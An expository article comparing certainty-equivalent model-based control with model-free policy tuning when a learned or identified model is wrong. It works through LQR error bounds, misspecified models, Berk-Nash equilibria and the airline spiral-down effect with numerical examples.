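# Certainty equivalence and model-free policy choice when a learned world model is wrong

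## Identified models, controllers and agents that plan

Control engineers make physical systems behave as their operators want by measuring them and adjusting their inputs. They seldom know a system exactly, so they often record how it responds to a range of inputs, fit a mathematical model to the record, and compute the control rule from the model. Some artificial-intelligence agents similarly learn a model that predicts the results of their actions and use it to plan. In both fields, the rule is computed from the model but applied to the real system. The model never matches the system exactly, and control engineers have spent decades studying the consequences of the mismatch.

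### The feedback loop

The Process Trainer PT326 is a laboratory device that works like a hairdryer. A fan blows air down a tube, a mesh of resistor wires heats the air at the inlet, and a thermocouple (an electrical thermometer) measures the temperature at the outlet. Suppose an operator wants to keep the outgoing air at one temperature and can change only the voltage across the wires.

The system is the real thing being controlled, here the tube, the wires and the air. Engineers usually call it the "plant" and AI researchers call it the "environment". A policy is a rule that maps the observations so far to the next action, so every controller is a policy. One example is "raise the voltage by a tenth of a volt for every degree the air is too cold". The cost is a number that scores the outcome, with lower being better. Here it could be the squared difference between the wanted and measured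 temperatures, added up over time, plus a penalty for electricity use.

The policy reads the thermocouple and sets the voltage, the voltage changes the air temperature, and the next reading reflects that change. This feedback loop lets a simple rule cope with an unforeseen draught. But heated air takes time to reach the sensor, so a policy that reacts strongly to an old reading will overshoot, overcorrect, and set the temperature swinging. If the swings grow instead of dying away, the loop is unstable.

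### Fitting a model to recorded data

System identification means building a mathematical model of a system from its recorded inputs and outputs. In *Nonlinear System Identification*, Schoukens and Ljung (2019) list its ingredients as the data, a set of candidate models, a method for choosing the one that best fits the data, and a validation procedure for deciding whether to trust the chosen model.

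MathWorks' *Estimating Simple Models from Real Laboratory Process Data* goes through these steps for the hairdryer. The data are 1,000 pairs of heater and thermocouple voltages, recorded every 0.08 seconds while the heater switched at random between two levels. The switching matters because data recorded at a constant voltage would not show how the air responds to a change. Engineers call an input that varies enough to identify a model "persistently exciting".

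The first 300 samples show that the outlet temperature starts to respond about three samples after the voltage changes. One candidate set therefore makes each temperature a weighted sum of the previous two temperatures and of the voltages three and four samples earlier. That leaves four unknown weights, and a least-squares fit (the choice that makes the sum of squared prediction errors smallest) gives

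yₜ = 1.274 yₜ₋₁ − 0.394 yₜ₋₂ + 0.067 uₜ₋₃ + 0.044 uₜ₋₄ + eₜ

where y is the thermocouple voltage, u the heater voltage, both measured from their averages, and e whatever the formula leaves unexplained. This is an identified model. It implies, for instance, that one extra volt on the heater, held indefinitely, eventually adds about 0.92 volts to the thermocouple reading. On a scale where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than always guessing the average, it scores 95% on the data used for the fit. For validation, MathWorks compares its fitted models with samples 800 to 900, which played no part in the fitting.

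The 95% needs careful interpretation because it measures predictions only one step ahead, made using the real temperatures up to that moment. Simulating many steps from the inputs alone is much harder, as Schoukens and Ljung point out, and even a very simple linear model can predict one step well if the samples come fast enough. Policy design usually depends on these longer simulations.

### Two routes from data to a policy

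An engineer can use the four weights to calculate which policy would hold the temperature at the lowest cost. This is the indirect method, which fits a model and then computes the policy from it. In the direct method, the engineer uses no model, but tries a policy on the real hairdryer, records the cost, adjusts the settings, and keeps the adjustments that lower the cost. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991) also distinguishes the two methods by whether they form an explicit model of the system.

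Direct methods are older than model-based ones. According to Gevers, in *Modelling, Identification and Control*, most control design before about 1960 used charts and graphical techniques rather than parametric models. Rudolf Kalman's work of 1960 then made it possible to compute optimal policies from a model, with early successes in aerospace, where accurate models were available. From 1965, identification theory extended this approach to systems that were too expensive to model from physics. Engineers of this period commonly computed the policy as if the identified model were exactly true, a practice called certainty equivalence. It is provably optimal in some problems and only a convenience in others.

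The subject began with the objection that such a policy suits the estimated system, which differs from the real one. Gevers gives an example in which a small difference has a large effect. One system settles towards its new level with a time constant of one second after a change of input. The other is identical except for an extra lag of a tenth of a second. Without feedback they respond almost alike, and a mild feedback policy keeps them close. Under a policy that multiplies every error by 100, the system without the extra lag moves smoothly to its target within a few hundredths of a second. The one with the lag overshoots by more than half and oscillates about five times a second before it settles, which an engineer who had identified the simpler system would not have expected.

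A model can also be very wrong and do little harm. Gevers gives an example of a model whose output keeps rising forever under a constant input, while the real system's output levels off. No engineer would accept the model on that evidence, yet under the same strong feedback policy the model and the real system behave almost identically. The harm a model's error does therefore depends on the policy as well as the size of the error.

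The predicted cost of a policy or plan is the cost calculated from the model, and the achieved cost is the cost of using it on the real system. Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *On Direct vs Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control*, measure suboptimality as the achieved cost minus the lowest cost that any inputs could have achieved on the real system.

A designer can use a model without fully trusting it. *On the Certainty-Equivalence Approach to Direct Data-Driven LQR Design* (2021) classifies methods in two separate ways, as direct or indirect and as certainty-equivalent or robust, where a robust method accounts for uncertainty. An indirect method can be either certainty-equivalent or robust.

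### The standard problems

Most theorems about model error concern a problem simple enough to solve exactly, the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. The system has a state x, a list of numbers that, together with the coming inputs, contains everything useful for predicting its future. The policy observes the whole state. "Linear" means that the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and input, plus noise, and "quadratic" means that the cost adds up squares:

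xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ, choosing inputs to minimise E Σ (xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ)

The matrices A and B describe the system, w is the noise, and E denotes an average over that noise. The designer chooses Q and R to weigh deviations from the target against effort. Given A and B, a standard matrix equation, the Riccati equation, yields the best policy, uₜ = −K xₜ, where xₜ is the state and K is a matrix of gains. When A and B are unknown, the indirect method estimates them by least squares and solves for K as though the estimates were right. *Direct Data-Driven Linear Quadratic Tracking via Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this method, which requires persistently exciting data, for the related problem of following a moving target.

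In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, LQG, the system and cost stay the same but the policy no longer sees the state. It sees only measurements that mix the state's components and add noise of their own, with both noises following the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution:

yₜ = C xₜ + vₜ

The optimal policy here runs a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the state from past inputs and measurements, and applies the LQR gains to that estimate as if it were the true state. Engineers use the phrase "certainty equivalence" both for this and for the different practice of treating an estimated model as the true model. The classical result about the state assumes that A, B and C are known.

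AI researchers usually start from a more general object, the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, a reward r arrives, and the system moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a:

p(s′ | s, a), with reward r(s, a)

Nothing has to be linear. States might be board positions or camera images, provided that the current state holds all the relevant history. The value of a state under some policy is the total reward to expect from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

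V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now, and at γ = 0.9 it counts for almost nothing.

Planning means using a model to work out good actions before taking them. If the model is small enough, a computer can find the best policy from a relation that the optimal value V* must satisfy in every state:

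V*(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)]

The sum runs over possible next states. The best total reward from a state comes from choosing the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Solving this equation for every state is infeasible in large problems. A common substitute is to compare action sequences over a limited number of steps, carry out only the first action of the best sequence, observe the result, and plan again. Engineers call this model predictive control. The equation also covers LQR, with reward equal to negative cost and often no discounting.

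### One problem, two vocabularies

Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that the two fields share an underlying problem and differ mostly in assumptions and priorities. Reinforcement learning, the AI field, covers methods that improve a policy using the rewards that follow its actions. The two fields' main terms correspond as follows.

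| Control engineering | AI research | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Environment | The system |
| Controller | Policy | The rule that selects actions |
| Cost | Reward, with the sign reversed | The score for each step |
| Cost-to-go | Value, with the sign reversed | The expected total from a state onwards |
| Identified model | World model | A description of the system fitted to data |
| Controller design | Planning | Computing actions or a policy from a model |
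| Indirect method | Model-based reinforcement learning | Fit a model, then use it |
| Direct method | Model-free reinforcement learning | Improve the policy without fitting a model |

Identified models and controllers are closely related to learned world models and agents that plan, but some of the differences matter. The term "world model" is used loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, includes video predictors that take no account of actions. An agent that plans needs a predictor whose forecast depends on the action it is considering. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) points to another difference. Classical identification assumes that the engineer knows which quantities make up the state and can measure them. An agent that learns from camera images has to learn its own internal description of the state and, at the same time,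 how that description changes, which gives it an additional way to go wrong. Zhu notes that once the agent has such a model, a common approach is to optimise decisions on the principle of certainty equivalence.

Q-learning is a model-free method, so the agent never estimates where its actions lead. Instead, it keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each real step, it moves the entry for that state and action towards the reward received plus γ times the highest entry for the new state. Sutton and colleagues report that, with a finite number of states and actions, the table converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate.

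The distinction between model-based and model-free methods is not sharp. Sutton and colleagues described a hybrid, Dyna, which applies the same learning rule to real experience and to imaginary experience from a learned model. A policy trained by trial and error in a physics simulator counts as model-free, because the algorithm treats the simulator as the environment and does not use its equations to plan. But the simulator is itself a model of the machine that will run the policy, and it may misrepresent that machine's friction or timing. Vernade and colleagues add that even the stored experience that many model-free methods replay can be considered a kind of model.

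### Noise and the wrong kind of model

In *Bridging direct & indirect data-driven control formulations via regularizations and relaxations*, Dörfler, Coulson and Markovsky (2021) separate choosing a class of candidate models from choosing the best-fitting member of that class. Error can enter at either step.

The warming effect of a plain resistor heater grows with the square of the voltage. If one volt warms the air by 1 degree, two volts warm it by 4 and three volts by 9. An engineer who knows this law but not its constant can estimate the constant from readings, but the estimate will be slightly off because the readings are noisy and limited in number. This is called variance error, and it shrinks as data grow. Four times as many readings will roughly halve the typical error.

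Another engineer assumes that warming is proportional to voltage, and tests the heater equally often at one volt and at two. As readings accumulate, the least-squares estimate approaches 1.8 degrees per volt. To get 9 degrees of warming, the engineer uses this model to choose five volts. The predicted error is zero, but the real heater delivers 25 degrees. Feedback from a thermometer would correct some of the mistake, but more readings at the same two voltages would not. This is bias error, and the set of proportional models is a misspecified model class because it does not contain the true system. The estimate also depends on which voltages are tested, since tests at two and three volts would have given about 2.7 degrees per volt.

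Bias can arise even in a linear system, without a curved response like the heater's. Krishnan and Pasqualetti trace it partly to an identified model with the wrong number of state variables. Bias is hard to avoid in nonlinear systems, where Schoukens and Ljung warn that the shortcomings of the model class often outweigh the noise. Building a world model of a kitchen or a road is also much more ambitious than modeling a heater.

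Does the engineers' complaint about designing for the estimated system also apply to AI agents that plan with a learned world model? And does tuning the policy directly on the real system avoid the model's error or only hide it?

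## Acting on an estimate as if it were true

"Certainty equivalence" is the name of both a theorem and the shortcut of treating an identified model as exact. Under the theorem, an engineer who knows a linear system exactly can ignore the random noise acting on it and still find the best policy. The theorem does not justify ignoring errors in the model. Whether the shortcut does harm depends mostly on how large those errors are.

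### What the theorem covers

Economists were the first to prove the certainty equivalence theorem. Herbert Simon proved it in 1956 for planners with quadratic objectives. Theil (1957) showed in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* that, under certain conditions, a planner's best first action is the one that would be best if every uncertain quantity equaled its mean.

A single step of a one-dimensional system is enough to see why. Let the next state be ax + bu + w, where the engineer knows a and b, and the noise w has mean zero and variance σ². If the cost is the square of the next state plus r times the square of the input, its expected value is

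E[(ax + bu + w)² + ru²] = (ax + bu)² + ru² + σ²

The noise adds σ² whatever the input, so the best input is the same with or without noise. The argument extends to many steps because the lowest expected future cost from a state x is always a multiple of x² plus a constant, so every step has the same form. Krishnan and Pasqualetti prove a version in which all the inputs are chosen at the start. They write the outputs as y = Gu + v, where the matrix G describes the system and v is the noise. The inputs that minimise the quadratic cost with v set to zero also minimise its average over v.

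Certainty equivalence can perform poorly when its assumptions don't hold. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* include a problem with only two possible actions, in which the noise is almost always −1 but occasionally large and positive, so that its average is zero. Planning for the average noise results in nearly three times the minimum cost.

The LQG version of certainty equivalence, which uses a Kalman filter's estimate in place of the unseen state, requires that the inputs not affect the quality of the measurements. Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, study a problem where the model is known exactly and only the state is uncertain. The sensor's reading is proportional to the input times the state, plus noise, so with no input it is pure noise. When the estimated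 state is near zero, the certainty-equivalent policy applies almost no input, and its readings carry almost no information about the state. For a middle range of signal strengths, this policy beats a plan fixed in advance by only a bounded amount, however long it runs, while the advantage of a policy that occasionally applies an extra input just to get a reading grows in proportion to time.

### What changes when the model is an estimate

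An engineer taking the shortcut puts estimates of a and b into the same formulas. Krishnan and Pasqualetti note that their result assumes the true G. To see what goes wrong without it, suppose the engineer knows that a = 2 but knows b only roughly, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If inputs cost nothing, the expected cost of one step is

E[(2x + bu + w)²] = (2x + u)² + 0.09u² + σ²

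The new term, 0.09u², grows with the input because an error in b multiplies the input, whereas noise is added to the state. Larger inputs are therefore riskier. The input with the lowest expected cost is about −1.83x, which is more cautious than the certainty-equivalent input of −2x.

Noise also changes from step to step and tends to average out, while the error in b stays the same. This constant error can do lasting damage, but the engineer can also discover it, because the system's response to each input gives information about b that helps in choosing later inputs. In Alexander Feldbaum's 1960 theory of dual control, the inputs serve both to control the system and to experiment on it, so the best policy may disturb the system on purpose. Gevers's *Identification for Control* describes dual control as a single optimisation covering both estimation and control, and reports that it proved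 computationally intractable even in the simplest cases. A policy that treats the estimate as true is easy to compute because it leaves out both the caution and the experimenting.

### A worked example

Take the system

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + buₜ + wₜ

with noise of variance 1, and let the cost be the long-run variance of x. Without control, the state doubles at every step. In the engineer's model b = 1, so the input u = −2x cancels the doubling exactly. Only the newest noise remains, and the predicted cost is 1. On the real system the same policy gives

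xₜ₊₁ = (2 − 2b)xₜ + wₜ = pxₜ + wₜ

The closed-loop factor p is the fraction of the state that carries over to the next step under the policy. If p lies between −1 and 1, the variance V settles where V = p²V + 1, so the achieved cost is 1/(1 − p²). An engineer who knew b would choose u = −2x/b and achieve a cost of 1, so any excess over 1 is due to the model's error.

| True b | Model error | p | Achieved cost | Loss | 4 × error² |
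|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.56 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.26 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | grows without limit | unbounded | 1.00 |

For small errors, the loss is close to four times the square of the error, so a 10% error in b gives a loss of only 4%. The approximation breaks down for larger errors, and at b = 0.5 the policy no longer holds the state near zero. If b is smaller still, the state grows exponentially. The predicted cost is 1 in every row, so the engineer cannot tell from the model which row describes the real system.

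### Why small errors cost so little

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives the basic reason the loss is quadratic. The cost of a linear policy changes smoothly with its gain, and the slope is zero at the best gain, so a small departure in any direction raises the cost by an amount proportional to the square of the departure. The textbook extends the argument to any model with a twice-differentiable cost, but also notes that the cost may be infinite.

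Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, turned this reasoning into a guarantee. Let ε be an upper limit on the errors in A and B, measured by the most that either error can stretch a vector of length one. If J* is the lowest possible cost and Ĵ is the cost that the certainty-equivalent policy achieves on the real system, then

Ĵ − J* ≤ C ε²

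The theorem requires a truly linear system with Gaussian noise, a fully observable state, and no more inputs than state variables. The designer must know the cost matrices Q and R, and both must be positive definite, so that every deviation and every input is penalized. The system must also be controllable, meaning that some sequence of inputs can move it from any state to any other. The error ε must be small enough to keep the right-hand side below the noise variance. The worked example violates the condition on R because it does not penalize inputs. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) covers such cases and again finds that the loss is quadratic near the true parameters.

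The proof has three steps. An error of size ε in the model changes the solution of the Riccati equation by an amount proportional to ε. The gain K then changes by an amount proportional to ε as well. Last comes an exact formula for the loss:

Ĵ − J* = tr[Σ (K̂ − K*)ᵀ (R + BᵀPB) (K̂ − K*)]

Here K̂ is the gain computed from the model, K* the best gain, P the Riccati solution for the true system, and tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The square arises because the error in the gain appears twice. The matrix Σ describes how widely the real state varies under the policy, and it grows without limit as the loop approaches instability, as V does in the table.

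The constant C depends on the noise variance, the number of inputs, the sizes of the system's matrices and of its best gain, and how unequally the cost function weights different directions. It is larger when the best policy brings the state back slowly or when moving the system takes a lot of effort. An engineer cannot calculate C exactly without knowing the system. No single constant works for all systems, because an estimation error of 0.01 can produce a model in which an input with a true effect of 0.01 does nothing. If the system is unstable, that model yields no usable policy.

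Mania and colleagues prove a similar quadratic bound for LQG. Its constants also depend on the system, so the bound is consistent with John Doyle's finding that LQG policies have no guaranteed stability margin.

### The comparison with a robust design

Two years earlier, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, had proposed a more careful method. They fit a model, estimate how wrong it could be, and then look for a policy that stabilises every system within that range while keeping a bound on the worst-case cost low. Their guarantee is

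(Ĵ − J*) / J* ≤ 5 (ε_A + ε_B‖K*‖) Ψ

where ε_A and ε_B limit the errors in the two matrices, ‖K*‖ is the size of the best gain, and Ψ measures how strongly the best closed loop amplifies disturbances. It holds as long as (ε_A + ε_B‖K*‖) Ψ is at most 1/5, so even at the edge of its range the policy costs at most twice the optimum.

Halving the model's errors halves the robust design's bound but divides the certainty-equivalent bound by four. Estimation errors typically shrink as 1/√N, where N is the number of experiments, so the robust bound shrinks as 1/√N and the certainty-equivalent bound as 1/N. Certainty equivalence therefore has the better guarantee on large datasets. But Mania and colleagues stress that their guarantee holds only when errors are much smaller than the robust guarantee requires, and they conclude that robustness is important when uncertainty is moderate.

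Dean and colleagues simulated a system with three weakly connected state variables, each of which grows by about 1% a step if left alone, and an objective that penalises effort a thousand times more heavily than deviation. They repeated the identification 100 times. With 60 experiments of six steps each, the certainty-equivalent policy stabilised the real system in only about 80 of the 100 cases, though in those it often outperformed the robust policies. The calculation gave no warning of the failures, whereas the robust method has no solution when the uncertainty is too large, which alerts the user to the problem.

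A simplified calculation shows how the failures can arise. One of the three variables, considered by itself, has a growth factor of 1.01. Suppose the engineer estimates it as 0.95, an error of about 6%. In the model, the state decays without control, and the objective penalizes control effort heavily, so the computed gain is only about 0.009. The real system needs gentle control, but this gain is too small to stabilize it. The closed-loop factor is about 1.001, so the state slowly grows.

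### Later bounds

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, removed the requirement that the system be controllable. Their bound applies to any system that some linear policy can stabilise, and after a standard rescaling of the cost and noise it reads

Ĵ − J* ≤ 142 ‖P‖⁸ (‖Â − A‖² + ‖B̂ − B‖²)

with the errors now measured by adding up the squares of all the matrix entries. The size of P reflects how expensive the system is to control even with perfect knowledge. The same quantity determines how small the errors must be for the bound to hold.

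Such bounds establish how the loss scales, but they are far too loose for setting tolerances. For the system xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + uₜ + wₜ with a cost of x² + u² per step, P is about 4.24 and the factor 142P⁸ is about 15 million. Yet estimating the input's coefficient as 1.1 instead of 1 raises the cost by only about 0.12 from its optimum of 4.24, roughly 12 times the squared error.

The quadratic scaling cannot be improved. According to the survey *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), for almost every experiment that records inputs and states, no strategy beats least squares followed by certainty equivalence by more than a constant factor.

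In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) analysed a robust design that minimises the worst-case loss relative to the best policy for each candidate system. They proved that its loss falls as 1/N, as it does for certainty equivalence, so a cautious design need not have the slower 1/√N rate. The constant in its bound is still at least as large as the one for certainty equivalence, but the robust guarantee often holds after fewer experiments. The number that suffices for certainty equivalence contains a term that grows as ‖P‖¹⁰. For the robust design, the corresponding term is the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and a measure of how hard it is for one policy to stabilise all the nearby systems, which can be as large as ‖P‖¹⁰ in bad cases. They note that these numbers of experiments are sufficient but may not be necessary.

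Real actuators also have limits, which the linear formulas ignore. *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* (2024) extends the analysis to planning under these limits. Its guarantee again holds only if a term for the short planning horizon and a term for the model's error together stay below 1.

### Learning while the policy is running

So far the engineer has collected data first, then chosen a policy and kept it. Even if the engineer keeps refitting the model during operation, an error can persist, because a certainty-equivalent policy can produce data in which the error doesn't show.

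In the earlier system with a cost of x² + u², an engineer whose model is a = 2 and b = 1 computes the policy u = −1.618x, with a closed-loop factor of 0.382 and a predicted cost of 4.24. If the real system has a = 1.191 and b = 0.5, its closed-loop factor under the same policy is 1.191 − 0.5 × 1.618, which is also 0.382. The real states therefore behave as the model predicts, and the achieved cost is also 4.24. But the best policy for the real system is u = −1.15x, with a cost of 3.74. The engineer's cost stays 13% higher than necessary even though every prediction is correct. A match between predicted and achieved cost is evidence about the policy in use, but it is little evidence about whether a better one exists.

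Simchowitz and Foster used such families of indistinguishable systems to prove a lower bound on regret, the total cost over T steps minus the cost of the best policy. When A and B are completely unknown, worst-case regret must grow at least as fast as √T, up to logarithmic factors. Adding random noise to the certainty-equivalent inputs and refitting the model from time to time achieves that rate. A run 100 times as long then accumulates about 10 times the regret, so the average regret per step approaches zero. In this problem, this crude form of experimenting recovers most of the benefit of dual control that certainty equivalence gives up.

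Sometimes even that is unnecessary. Vignola and colleagues showed that if model errors that cannot be detected under the best policy also do not raise the cost, certainty equivalence needs added noise only for a short initial period. Its expected regret then grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of T. The earlier example with free inputs meets this condition. If a is unknown too, a system with a = 1.8 and b = 0.9 behaves the same under u = −2x as the modelled one with a = 2 and b = 1, but u = −2x is the best policy for both.

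### Which failures belong to the shortcut

One way to assign the blame is to ask whether another policy, computed from the same information, would have avoided the failure.

Suppose the engineer in the worked example measured b = 1 on a new heater and knows that wear can reduce b to as little as 0.5. The policy u = −2x loses control of a fully worn heater. The policy u = −2.67x keeps the cost at or below 1.8 over the whole range, although it is no longer optimal for a new heater. The first policy fails because certainty equivalence left out wear that the engineer knew about. The unstable cases in the simulations by Dean and colleagues look similar, since their robust method could find stabilising policies from data on which the certainty-equivalent design often failed.

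Now suppose that b could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. A fixed gain must be greater than 2 to stabilise the system at the lower end and less than 2 to stabilise it at the upper end, so no fixed linear policy works for the whole range, however carefully the engineer accounts for uncertainty. The model's possible error is too large, and the engineer needs more data to reduce it, either before the policy starts or while it runs.

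The bounds apply to both variance error and bias error. With informative data from a linear system, the engineer can expect the model's error to fall below the threshold eventually, after which treating the estimate as true loses little performance. If the model class is misspecified, bias may keep the error above the threshold permanently. A nonlinear system may have no true A and B from which to measure ε, in which case the theorem of Mania and colleagues does not apply.

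## Models that stay wrong however much data they get

If a model class is misspecified, the fitted model converges to the member of the class closest to the system on the data collected. That model need not lead to the best policy. When the policy also produces the data, refitting the model can keep a bad policy in place or make it worse.

### A better fit and a worse choice

Suppose an agent can take three actions, numbered −1, 1 and 2, which always pay 0.5, −3 and 2. Action 2 is the best, but the agent does not know the payoffs. It assumes that they are proportional to the action's number:

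payoff = θ × action

This class is misspecified, since no value of θ gives even two of the three payoffs correctly. The agent has tried action 1 eight times and action 2 twice. Least squares gives

θ = Σ (action × payoff) / Σ action² = (8 × (−3) + 2 × 4) / (8 × 1 + 2 × 4) = −1

| Action | True payoff | Prediction with θ = −1 | Prediction with θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |
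| 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |

Over the ten trials, θ = −1 has a mean squared error of 6.4, while θ = 0.5 fits worse, with an error of 10. But an agent that uses θ = −1 takes action −1 and earns 0.5 each time, while one that uses θ = 0.5 takes action 2 and earns 2.

Only the sign of θ affects the choice. Action 2 looks best when θ is positive and action −1 looks best when it is negative, while action 1 never looks best. But the losses from action 1 pull θ below zero, so describing an action the agent would never choose makes the model's single parameter worse for the decision. Researchers who train world models call this kind of gap between accurate prediction and good action "objective mismatch".

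More trials in the same proportions would not help, since 8,000 trials of action 1 and 2,000 of action 2 again give θ = −1. The agent would do better with a different mix, such as five trials of each action, which gives θ = 0.2 and leads it to take action 2.

### When the policy supplies the data

The agent now takes action −1 repeatedly and refits θ to all its trials. After 16 more trials θ has moved from −1 to −0.75, and after 1,000 it is about −0.508. It approaches −0.5, where the predicted payoff of action −1 matches the 0.5 that the agent receives. The agent never goes back to action 2, whose predicted payoff approaches −1.

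An engineer with a correct model class can get stuck in a similar way, with accurate predictions and a needlessly costly policy, but occasional random inputs then reveal the error. Here they may not. Suppose the agent picks one of the three actions at random on a fraction ε of its trials and takes the action with the highest predicted payoff on the rest. As long as that action is −1, θ tends to

(−0.5 + 2ε/3) / (1 + ε)

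which stays negative unless ε is more than three quarters. An agent that acts at random half the time takes action 2 on a sixth of its trials and earns 2 every time, yet θ settles at about −0.11 and action −1 still looks best.

If the agent had started with action 2, θ would have approached 1, the model would have predicted action 2's payoff correctly, and the agent would have kept taking that action. The agent can therefore settle into either of two outcomes, one four times as good as the other, depending on its early data.

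*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014), an economics paper, gives a general definition of such resting points. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs put all their weight on the models in its class that come closest to the truth on the data the policy produces. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under the true system to its probability under the model. If the model assumes Gaussian noise of a fixed size, minimizing this divergence amounts to least squares. Both of the agent's resting points meet the definition.

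Esponda and Pouzo prove that if agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and act optimally on them, their behaviour can converge only to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. It need not converge at all. They cite Nyarko's example of a monopolist with the wrong demand model for whom no single price is an equilibrium. Agents with correct models can also be in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, which can then be an ordinary Nash equilibrium, so reaching one does not by itself show that a model is wrong.

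Another of their examples is an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then watches another. The two performances are unrelated, but the instructor assumes that the second equals the first plus a fixed effect of the praise or criticism. If the instructor praises above-average performances and criticises below-average ones, the second performance will on average be 0.8 standard deviations better than the first after criticism and 0.8 worse after praise, because the first was unusually bad or good. In the best-fitting model, criticism therefore improves performance and praise worsens it, and watching more students will not correct this error.

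### Airline seats

Airlines have faced the same problem in practice. An airline that sells cheap and full-fare tickets for one flight usually sets a protection level, the number of seats it holds back for full-fare customers. Under the usual formula, Littlewood's rule, the airline holds back another seat as long as the probability of selling it at full fare is greater than the ratio of the cheap fare to the full fare. It calculates that probability from a distribution of full-fare demand, which it estimates from past flights.

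*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses what happens when an airline's assumptions about its customers are wrong. Some customers will pay full fare but buy a cheap ticket if one is available. If the airline ignores this and releases more cheap seats, it sells fewer full-fare tickets, concludes that demand for them is lower, and releases even more cheap seats on the next flight. As this repeats, full-fare sales, protection levels (the number of seats reserved for full-fare customers) and revenue can all fall.

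In a conference paper of the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) worked through an example of a flight with 100 seats, a full fare of 1 and a cheap fare of 0.7. The revenue manager expects an average of 75 customers who want only cheap tickets, followed by an average of 75 who want only full-fare tickets. There are actually three groups averaging 50 customers each, and the middle group will buy either ticket but prefers the cheap one. The best protection level, meaning the number of seats reserved for full-fare sales, is 95, but the manager's model gives 70.

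That first mistake is fairly mild. Holding back 95 seats brings in revenue equal to about 96 full fares, and holding back 70 brings in about 91. The manager then updates the protection level after each flight, using the number of full-fare tickets sold as the measure of demand. That number can hardly exceed the seats left for full-fare customers, so the manager can almost never tell from the record that the airline held back too few. In ten simulated histories that start with all 100 seats protected, the level falls to the worst possible value, where revenue is only about 71, compared with about 91 for a manager who computed 70 seats once and never updated it.

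### Why control error is not just prediction error

A natural response to this kind of failure among control engineers is to fit the model to whatever matters for the policy. In the early 1990s, several groups tried this by matching the identification criterion to the control criterion. *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design* (Gevers, 2001) shows how close this comes to working, using model reference control, in which the designer prescribes how the closed loop should behave.

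Let the real system turn an input signal u into an output y = G₀u + v, where v is noise and G₀ is a linear rule that acts on the whole signal. Such rules combine like ordinary multiplication. The policy is u = C(r − y), where r is the target signal. The designer has a model G and computes the C for which

1 / (1 + GC) = S

where S is the prescribed factor by which feedback should shrink disturbances. If the model were exact and there were no noise, the output would be ŷ = GCr / (1 + GC). On the real system the output is y. Substituting u = C(r − y) gives

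S(y − Gu) = [(1 + GC)y − GCr] / (1 + GC) = y − ŷ

The left-hand side is the model's prediction error on the real data, filtered by S. The right-hand side is the control error, the difference between what the closed loop does and what the designer intended. Because the two are equal, minimising the filtered prediction error appears to minimise the control error too.

But the policy C was itself computed from the model. If θ now stands for the model's parameters, the equation really reads

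y(θ) − ŷ = S [y(θ) − G(θ)u(θ)]

Ordinary identification uses recorded signals y and u and varies θ only inside G. But changing θ would also change the policy and therefore the signals, and the engineer has no recordings under the new policy. Gevers concludes that standard identification methods cannot minimise this error. Engineers therefore run the current policy, fit a model to the filtered data, compute a new policy from the model, and repeat.

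The resistor heater, whose warming grows with the square of the voltage, shows how this can go wrong. An engineer who assumed that warming was proportional to voltage estimated 1.8 degrees per volt, applied five volts to get 9 degrees, and got 25. Refitting to that reading alone gives 5 degrees per volt, so the engineer applies 1.8 volts and gets 3.24 degrees. The next refit brings the estimate back to 1.8 degrees per volt, so the engineer applies five volts again and the cycle repeats forever. If the engineer instead moves the estimate only halfway towards each new reading, it goes from 1.8 to 3.4 and then to 3.02 degrees per volt, and the heater delivers 7.0 and then 8.9 degrees. The model is now nearly right at the voltage the engineer uses, though it is still wrong at other voltages.

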